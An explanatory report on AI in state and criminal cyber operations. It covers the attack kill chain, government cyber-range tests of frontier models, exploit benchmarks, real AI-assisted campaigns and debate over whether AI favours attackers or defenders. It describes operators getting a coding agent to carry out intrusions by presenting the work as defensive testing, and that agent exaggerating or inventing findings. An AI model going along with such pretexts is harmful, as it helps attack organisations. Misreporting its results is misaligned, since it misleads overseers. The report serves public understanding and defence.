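# Governing the risks of AI in cyber operations, and the role of the military

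## What are cyber operations, and who conducts them?

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt, damage or defend computer systems. States conduct these operations against each other, and criminal groups conduct them for money. Until recently, a skilled person had to direct nearly every step. AI systems can now do much of that work themselves, and armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the most capable users of these systems. Governing AI in cyber operations means deciding, through laws, company policies and international agreements, who may use these systems, for what purposes, and under whose control.

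According to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the audit body of the US Congress, attackers strike American government and private systems thousands of times a day. Their targets include water, energy, telecommunications and finance systems, which are called critical infrastructure because essential services depend on them.

### Espionage, disruption and defence

Espionage copies information and, if successful, leaves the victim's systems running as before. Disruption stops a system, damages it or corrupts its data. Defence means keeping intruders out, finding those who get in and restoring what they broke. Security specialists classify the harms by which property an intruder violates: confidentiality (someone read the data), integrity (someone changed it) or availability (nobody can use it).

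These are differences of purpose, which is hard to determine from inside a network because spies and saboteurs both need lasting access and get it in much the same way. Two Chinese campaigns show how analysts try to infer purpose from the choice of target. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment described one of them, Volt Typhoon, as an effort to gain access to critical infrastructure ahead of time, for attacks during a crisis or conflict. The assessment also described a compromise of American telecommunications networks, which suggests espionage because phone networks carry valuable conversations. A water utility holds few secrets, so an intruder who stays hidden in one probably has a purpose other than spying. These inferences are uncertain, though, because access to a phone network would also help someone who wanted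 to shut it down.

Attackers also often use espionage to prepare for disruption. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University imagine an attack on an election. The attacker first reads the electoral commission's internal documents and learns when it prints the voter rolls, then wipes the servers just before that date. An investigator who found the intruder a week before the wipe would have seen only someone reading files.

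Defensive operations can be hard to distinguish from the other two kinds. When an agency breaks into a rival's network to learn what attack is coming, its purpose is defensive, but the rival sees a break-in.

### The seven stages of an attack

The usual description of an attack comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) drew on intrusions that the company's response team observed from 2004 to 2010. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, in which forces find, fix, track, target, engage and assess an enemy, and a failure at any link interrupts the whole process. Their version has seven stages, which they use for both espionage and attack.

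An invented burglary makes the stages easier to follow. A shipping firm keeps its ledgers in a third-floor archive, and a rival wants access to them. Guards at the entrance open every parcel except crates from the company that supplies the office plants, because they know that company.

| Stage | On a computer network | At the shipping firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | The attacker picks a target and studies its staff, suppliers and equipment | The rival watches the entrance and notices that the guards never open the plant crates |
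| 2. Weaponisation | The attacker combines a way in with a program for remote control, inside something that looks harmless | The rival builds an identical crate with room for an accomplice |
| 3. Delivery | The package reaches the target, typically by email, website or USB stick | A van drops off the crate on the usual day |
| 4. Exploitation | The package takes advantage of a flaw, or of a trusting user, and the attacker's code runs | The guards wave the crate through, and the accomplice climbs out upstairs |
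| 5. Installation | The attacker's program secures lasting access | The accomplice copies the key to a back door |
| 6. Command and control | The program contacts the attacker, who can now direct it | The accomplice phones the rival for instructions |
| 7. Actions on objectives | The attacker steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to another system | The accomplice photographs the ledgers, rewrites them or burns them |

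An observer may be unable to tell whether a cyber operation is espionage or sabotage until its final step, when the intruder steals information or causes damage. Security testers hired by the targeted organisation can also use the same methods to break in.

In this story, the guards' habit is a vulnerability, which in computing means a flaw in software, hardware or cryptography that an attacker could use. The crate is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. A patch corrects the flaw, as an order to open every crate would. The order protects only the branches that carry it out, and many owners of computer systems install patches late or never. Until the firm notices the habit, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Whoever finds a zero-day can report it, so that everyone gets the patch, or keep it secret and use it. Doing both is difficult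 because a patch that protects a state's own hospitals also protects its adversary's ministries.

Hutchins and colleagues thought zero-days get too much attention. An attacker with a new exploit still has to get through the other six stages, usually with tools that defenders have seen before. In one of their examples, an attacker tried three times in seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and in doing so discovered a zero-day. In March the attacker used the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route. This got past the earlier defences, but a measure at another stage stopped the attempt. By June the defenders had protections from the second stage to the sixth. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage, since blocking any one stage stops the attack.

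That conclusion rests on the premise that attackers reuse their tools because new ones are expensive, which weakens if AI makes new tools cheap. Intruders also move faster than they used to. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reported figures that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, took from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2018 an intruder needed hours to move from the first compromised machine to others, but by 2025 the average was 29 minutes.

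Some intruders also skip much of the chain. GAO describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords, without needing a zero-day. The compromised devices had weak passwords and lacked multi-factor authentication.

### The main state actors

US Cyber Command is the military command for cyberspace. The defence secretary ordered its creation in 2009, and it absorbed two earlier task forces, one defensive and one offensive. It still conducts both kinds of operation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the command defends critical infrastructure and democratic processes, protects the defence department's own networks, contributes cyber capabilities to other commands' campaigns, and works with allies. Congress gave it about $2.7 billion for the 2025 fiscal year.

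The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It shares a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, with Cyber Command, and one person runs both, an arrangement that officials call the dual hat. General Joshua Rudd has held both posts since March 2026. The Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 after a delay over his experience and his understanding of the limits on surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). In September Rudd began to reorganise the NSA into five centres, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, but the people who break into networks and those who protect them will still work for the same director. The agency's elite hacking group will probably belong to the global intelligence centre, according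 to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*.

In 2022 the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored a study of whether one person should lead both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. General Timothy Haugh, who later led both, said the study had found that separate leaders would make national security "more costly and less decisive". Disrupting an enemy's network usually means losing the chance to spy on it, and a single leader can choose between the two quickly, but can also do so without anyone of equal rank arguing the other side. The study's sponsors had a stake in the outcome, and the Congressional Research Service lists an independent study, conducted outside the defence and intelligence departments, among the options open to Congress.

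Britain divides the work differently, with GCHQ, its signals intelligence and cyber agency, involved in all three kinds of operation. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, defends the country's networks and helps victims of attacks. The National Cyber Force, created in 2020 as a partnership between defence and intelligence, conducts offensive operations. Its task is to "disrupt, deny, degrade and contest" those who would harm the United Kingdom and its allies (National Cyber Force, 2021). Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), and they serve under a unified command, according to the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. The UK government says the force's uses include countering terror plots and supporting military operations.

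American and British officials repeatedly name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as cyber adversaries. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, told Congress that all four would keep trying to break into American networks to gather intelligence, make money and create options for later disruption. She described China and Russia as the most persistent (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). North Korea stands out for theft. Its hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helps pay for its weapons programme. Western governments have publicly blamed particular services, including China's Ministry of State Security and People's Liberation Army, Russia's GRU, FSB and SVR, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

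States conduct much of this work through other groups. The Independent, reporting on the National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 review, wrote that hostile states attack Britain either directly or through groups that operate at arm's length from the authorities. Russia also tolerates criminals whose activities often serve the state, according to Cyber Command's acting head in 2025. This makes it harder to say who is responsible, so counts of "state" attacks depend on judgement. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, gives one such count. The figure is narrower than the title suggests. The centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters of them had links to states. The count excludes attacks that never reached the centre.

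All these accounts are obviously slanted. The American and British bodies describe themselves in terms of defence and responsibility, while their adversaries describe them differently and say little about their own services.

### Frontier models, open weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to build one, and most keep their models on their own servers. Customers send requests to the company, which can refuse them, keep records or close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers, or "weights", that training produces) and run the model on their own machines, so the developer can neither watch what users do with it nor take it back.

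Stolen or leaked software is hard to recall. Dubber and Lazar point to the Shadow Brokers, a group that published NSA hacking tools, which then spread quickly to criminals and others. They expect the same of AI built for attack, since someone who obtained only the model's weights could rebuild the rest of the system. This is one reason they doubt that controls modelled on those for nuclear material would work.

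Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent plans and takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. GAO describes an incident from June 2026 in which an attacker set several agents to work in a private test laboratory. The agents collected attack techniques from security research, tried them against commercial security products and reported which techniques went undetected. An autonomous cyber agent goes further and conducts a whole operation without continuous human direction. It replaces the person who, in the attacks that Hutchins and colleagues studied, took over at the sixth stage with "hands on the keyboard".

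### Catastrophic risk

Most cyber operations, including very expensive ones, are not catastrophes. Dubber and Lazar use the American jurist Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risk: "events of low or unknown probability that if they occur inflict enormous losses". Posner adds that much of the loss often can't be measured in money. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, is near the bottom of Posner's scale, below large asteroid strikes and pandemics.

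The definition sets a high bar. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that spread worldwide in 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage by Dubber and Lazar's figures, but neither came close to the tsunami in lives lost. The definition also covers any cause. If the losses were large enough, a war that began with a misread intrusion would qualify, as would a long power outage or an agent that its operators could not stop. The words "or unknown" matter too, because there is no record of such events from which to calculate their likelihood.

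### Buyer, regulator, attacker, defender

A state can play four roles with a frontier model, and the larger cyber powers tend to play all of them. It can buy the model for its own agencies and regulate the company that makes it. Its military and intelligence services can use the model, or the flaws it finds, against other states. It also has to defend its population against everyone else who does the same.

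Military purchases of AI for cyber operations are growing fast. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for the following year, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). A government that depends on a supplier has a reason to regulate it leniently. The government also gains a way to pressure the supplier, because it can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

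Parts of the government also have conflicting aims. Regulators may want a model to refuse all help with attacks, while the armed forces want a version that does not refuse. Withholding a powerful model keeps it from criminals for a while, but also from hospitals and water companies that could have used it to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. When a model finds a zero-day, defenders want it patched, but spies may prefer to keep it secret.

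The same people also move between these roles, or hold several at once. Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command until 2024, now sits on the board of OpenAI, which builds frontier models. Otto reported that Nakasone thinks defenders currently have an advantage in AI that adversaries have yet to match. Nakasone is better placed than most to know and may well be right, but the view is also convenient for a company that sells AI to defenders. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, who already had duties on AI, was due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Until the Senate confirms a permanent director, Clayton would be responsible both for agencies that can benefit from an unpatched flaw and for the office that coordinates the country's defences against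 it.

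## How capable is AI at cyber operations, and does it favour attack or defence?

By December 2026 the strongest AI models could take over a simulated company network without human help, even when the network followed standard security practice. Most real attacks that use AI are cruder and exploit weaknesses the victim could have fixed long before. Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers probably have the advantage for now, mainly because they can tolerate mistakes by an AI agent that defenders often can't.

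### Tests on simulated networks

Most of the public measurements of AI's cyber capabilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. They give a model a goal, such as taking control of the network, and measure how far it gets on its own.

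AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Every run begins with the intruder already on the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in. A run ends when the model completes the last step or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

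In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on such an attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt, though none had finished. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper on access to frontier AI (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), recounts that the models did badly at working out what a program does without its source code and at managing several processes at once.

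A month later, Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten runs, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The July figures in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

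| Model | Average progress, of 32 steps | Runs that finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), May 2026 | no figure | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | no figure | 6 |
| Best US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The newer Mythos version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, which no earlier model had done. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in a power station or waterworks.

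UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table overstates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards themselves.

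The release of a comparable open-weight model therefore roughly marks when everyone else gets an ability that the leading companies already have. In July AISI estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was consistent with that estimate. Its weights came out in November, and it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new ranges with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

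An AI that finishes only one run in ten can still be useful to an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. At the NCSC's price of £65 per attempt, ten attempts would cost £650.

Treating the runs as independent may overstate a model's chance of succeeding with more tries, because a model that gets stuck at step 17 may get stuck there every time. Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 1%, or of 40%, could plausibly have finished one run in ten. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten more tries would be about 10% if the true rate were 1%, and about 99% if it were 40%. The averages in the table are better evidence of a gap between Kimi K3 and the American models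 than the counts of finished runs are.

### Turning flaws into exploits

A range mainly tests whether a model can find its way through a network. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether it can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites (Lee and Brumley, 2026). V8 runs on billions of devices and is a hard target. Google has added many layers of protection and offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

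The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. An automatic grader checks for 16 abilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to crashing the program to making it run code the attacker chooses. For many of these, the grader sets a new random challenge each time, so a claim of success isn't enough to pass.

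In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found a wide gap between eight publicly available models and the best unreleased one, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The public models routinely crashed the target program but almost never completed an exploit. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw, when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI found that by July the most capable models completed exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 completed none.

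Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such benchmarks, the public leaderboard reports the average share of the 16 abilities that a model demonstrates. A score of 32% therefore does not mean that the model breaks into a third of browsers.

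ExploitBench shows the model the patch, so it doesn't test the search for zero-days. It comes closer to measuring what happens after a software supplier publishes a fix, when attackers can study the patch and use what they learn against anyone who hasn't installed it.

Models can find new flaws too. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. AppSec Adventures noted that it also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic expects writing exploits to require much less expertise as models this capable become widely available. Criminals or spies have already tried using AI for this. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Google disrupted the first known campaign to use a zero-day exploit that AI had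 developed.

### The models of autumn 2026

AISI expected its next range to last much longer. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find, so a model had to discover a way through that the builders didn't know about.

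Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. The results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, took the times and costs from the technical report:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
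| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The widely reported run was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, taking 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 3% of the time.

The models' methods may matter more than their score. They tested hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Hutchins and colleagues had counted on attackers reusing old tools, but attackers have less reason to do so when a run costs a few hundred dollars.

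The test also had some peculiarities, described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it had in earlier tests. A configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after a successful break-in, though without any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI plans to run the next version from both outside and inside the network, to test breaking in separately from moving around.

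Other tests of the Astra models show less even progress. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of short challenges. Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and exploitation, while Sol succeeded 85% of the time. In evasion, which means avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its successful attacks "did not extend" to fully hardened targets.

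Some benchmark scores are high partly because the model read about the flaws during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score on one benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when testers rebuilt the benchmark without historical vulnerabilities. Even a score of 39% would be serious for the software's owners. Memory is less of a concern with Zero Energy, because the route had not been planted and nobody had written about it.

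OpenAI rates the two Astra models "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber ability. It says that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and write exploits for them against "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating, and they do fit the claim about working without guidance. But results from one small simulated network cannot establish the claim about "many well-protected systems". That claim also seems at odds with Irregular's finding on hardened targets, although "well-protected" and "fully hardened" may just be different standards.

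### What a range leaves out

The most important thing these ranges lack is a team of human defenders. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but nobody watching for intruders. The Last Ones had neither, and models were not penalised for triggering alerts. The ranges therefore test how well models can break into systems, but not whether they can evade people trying to stop them.

AI agents have so far been noisy, because they try many things quickly and each attempt can leave a trace. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an evaluation from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported in June that models left warning signals when under pressure from defences, missed hidden routes, and varied a lot in their results from run to run. Those findings predate the Astra models, but Irregular's flat score for evasion suggests that stealth has improved more slowly than other skills.

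Defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of getting in by detecting and responding to failed attempts. In the earlier model, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success. If the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out for good when they do, the attacker's chance of ever getting in drops from 65% to about 18%.

The company Alias Robotics has tried something like this with an automated defender that closed routes and changed rules during the attack. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the company's paper, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. The wide range and the fact that Alias Robotics sells such systems are reasons for caution, but this is the right kind of experiment and there should be more of them.

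Detection protects a particular victim much better than it protects everyone. A criminal who wants money from any company can make one attempt on each of ten companies and expect about one success, however quickly the other nine react. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't spread attempts across other targets in this way.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than a range, because they have forgotten machines, weak passwords like those in GAO's February 2026 case, and employees who open attachments. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for what a model can do in a similar setting. But the results don't establish a minimum or maximum for what the same model would do against a bank with a good security team.

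### AI in real operations

The first well-documented case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a campaign it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The operators had built a control system around Anthropic's coding agent and got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive security testing. They used the system to target about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

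According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It studied the targets, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved through networks, sorted what it stole and wrote up its own activity. People stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the tools were mostly simple ones that anyone can download. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, a familiar problem with AI, so people had to check them.

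That estimate measures the share of work done by the model, which can do 90% of the work and still be far from independent if a person makes the few decisions that matter. For governance, the saving in labour may matter more than the model's independence, since one team could pursue 30 targets at once. A suspected Chinese operation against Asian governments, reported in August 2026, indicates that GTG-1002 was not a one-off.

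The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, found in early 2026 that fully autonomous attacks were still unreliable. That was reasonable at the time, because no model had finished The Last Ones and the best-known real operation had needed people to catch things the model made up. Within the year, one model had finished The Last Ones, others had followed, and two had solved a much harder range in every completed run. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The Safety Report's judgement no longer holds for undefended or lightly defended networks, but nobody has published a test that would overturn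 it for networks with alert defenders.

In the autumn, attackers of ordinary skill caught up. In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many used software frameworks designed for security testing that let an AI agent run standard hacking tools. One such framework was reportedly used in an October compromise of the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The attackers ran these frameworks on cheap open-weight models or on models accessed through illegal resellers.

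The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers used. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little. They were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this could change if toolmakers start to care about stealth. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that standard good practice could have prevented "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

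These attacks differ greatly from the Zero Energy runs. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI scales up the exploitation of existing gaps but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. The Zero Energy runs partly undermine this claim, because the models found their own route through a network with sound security, although they started inside it. It is not yet publicly known whether a model can get into such a network from outside, and much current security advice depends on the answer.

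### The case that AI favours attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has made the clearest argument that AI favours attack. Attackers know when an exploit has worked, because their program on the victim's machine contacts them. AI agents do well at tasks with such a clear signal, since they can try, fail and adjust. Defenders rarely get such a signal. If nothing happens after they change a firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

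Errors can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. When an attacker's agent fails, the attacker usually loses a little money and time. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a bad patch could cut off the remote access that staff depend on, which is the sort of harm the defender was trying to prevent. Martin quotes Chismon as saying that a board would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

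Intruders now spread from the first machine to others within about half an hour, though, so a defence that waits for human approval may act too late.

The same asymmetry affects patching. Suppose a hospital takes two weeks to install a patch, and attackers used to need three weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit, so the hospital was protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days with every serious patch, even though it patches as quickly as before. These numbers are invented, but ExploitBench suggests that the best models can already do much of the work of developing an exploit for a difficult target.

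There are also more patches to install. Large suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). A software company may be able to patch that quickly, but a hospital that can't restart its scanners during the day probably won't.

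Several people with experience of attack or defence expect a difficult period. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that new AI capabilities could tip the balance towards attackers. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, foresees "a near-term window" in which attackers have a unique advantage. Timothy Haugh, the former head of the NSA and Cyber Command, thinks that sectors with few resources will suffer most and will need federal help, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Mandia now runs a company that would profit from this fear, but Chismon has no product to sell and agrees with him about the near term.

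### The case that AI favours defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. A company has a map of its own network, the passwords and often the source code, while an intruder has to discover this information from inside while trying to avoid detection. The company can also have an agent search for weak points before an attack, and test the agent's proposals on a copy of the system.

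Britain's experience is encouraging. Expert Insights reported that officials there say they are finding vulnerabilities in government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to find. The AI Security Institute and the NCSC describe in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon's warning applies partly to Cyber Shield, his own agency's project, and he accepts that making such agents safe enough to act alone is an unsolved problem.

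Defence also has economies of scale, because a supplier that fixes a flaw in a browser protects every user who installs the update, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, therefore thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use AI to find the flaws in their own products, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. A program contains a finite number of flaws, so if its maker finds most of them first, attackers will have fewer left to exploit.

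The supply of flaws may not shrink, however, because people keep writing software. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that people with little coding experience now use AI to produce programs that end up in company systems and shared libraries. If AI adds flaws to new code as fast as it removes them from old code, suppliers will have to keep fixing flaws just to maintain their current level of security.

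Paul Nakasone thinks defenders are currently ahead because they have better models than their adversaries. Defenders with early access to a restricted model do have this advantage for some months. AISI likewise treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare. But defenders benefit only if they use that time, and most organisations with early access are not the ones that patch late.

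### Costs and the late patchers

The low price of running a model can help defenders as well as attackers. If $168 of computing is enough to find a route through a network like Zero Energy, the network's owner can spend the same amount to find it first. Weaker models cost even less to run. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's models of the previous winter.

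The two sides differ in what comes after the search. An attacker needs only one route into a network and can use it at once, while the owner has to find as many as possible, decide which matter, repair them without breaking anything, and repeat the process when the network changes. Computing is a small part of the owner's costs, and most of the rest is skilled staff time. AI has made the search cheaper for both sides but has so far helped less with repairs.

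AI may therefore favour defence for some organisations and attack for others. A browser maker with its own security researchers and early access to the best models could well become safer. A small water company with one technician, old equipment and a long list of uninstalled patches has none of those advantages but faces attackers with the same models, and they can choose which of the two to target. Since the water company's customers depend on it as much as anyone depends on a browser, average security could improve while serious harm increases.

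### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The evidence so far is ambiguous. By late September 2026, suppliers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, British officials still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of new vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These findings can both be true, because attackers may have switched to AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway. We therefore can't tell from a count of AI-assisted attacks whether more victims are being harmed, or harmed more severely.

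Better evidence would come from cyber ranges that include defenders. Testers could have the same model attack the same network under four conditions: with no defenders, with a human team, with an AI defender that needs approval for each action, and with an AI defender that acts alone. If the AI that needs approval did hardly better than no defenders, and the one that acts alone kept breaking the network, Chismon would be right. If an AI defender under light supervision stopped most attacks without much damage, the case that AI favours attackers would lose its main support.

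Incident data could answer the question about patching. The useful comparison is between the time attackers take to first exploit a flaw after its patch is published and the time different kinds of organisation take to install the patch. If the first falls faster than the second, exposure is growing. A breakdown by sector would show whether hospitals and water companies are falling behind banks. Suppliers could also report how many serious flaws successive AI models find in the same mature program. If stronger models keep finding fewer, the program probably has few serious flaws left to find.

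Until now, investigators of hacks have mostly found old weaknesses, such as missing patches, weak passwords and services that should never have been exposed to the internet. The most worrying sign would be AI agents breaking into significant numbers of organisations that don't have these weaknesses. Basic security would then no longer be enough, and the NCSC's current advice would need replacing.

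## How do armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI in cyber operations?

The US armed forces openly use AI agents to search their own networks for intruders, with people supervising. They are also buying AI that helps choose targets and plan attacks. How far American agencies already use AI to break into foreign networks is less clear, because the most specific claims come from leaked documents and anonymous sources. The main American programmes on the public record are:

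| Programme | Purpose | Status in autumn 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Cyber Operations (Cyber Command) | Analysis, planning and shared tools for attack and defence | $138 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Budget documents |
| Task Force Lexington (Army) | Agents that do the jobs of analysts and network defenders | At work on the Army's network, supervised | Commander's public statements |
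| Project Griffin (Army) | Agents that respond to intrusions automatically | Pilot, with two companies selected | Public call for bids |
| ECHOTRIBBLE (Army) | Agents that attack adversaries' systems | In development | Leaked contractor documents |
| Mythos at the National Security Agency | Reportedly, offensive operations | Unconfirmed | Anonymous sources |

### Cyber Command's budget

Congress started US Cyber Command's spending on AI when its defence act for fiscal 2023 required the command to write a five-year plan for the technology. In 2024 the command set up an AI task force inside its Cyber National Mission Force, which counters foreign hackers. Its first request for dedicated AI money was $5 million for fiscal 2026, to fund data standards and trials of new tools, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*. A year later the command asked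 for $138 million.

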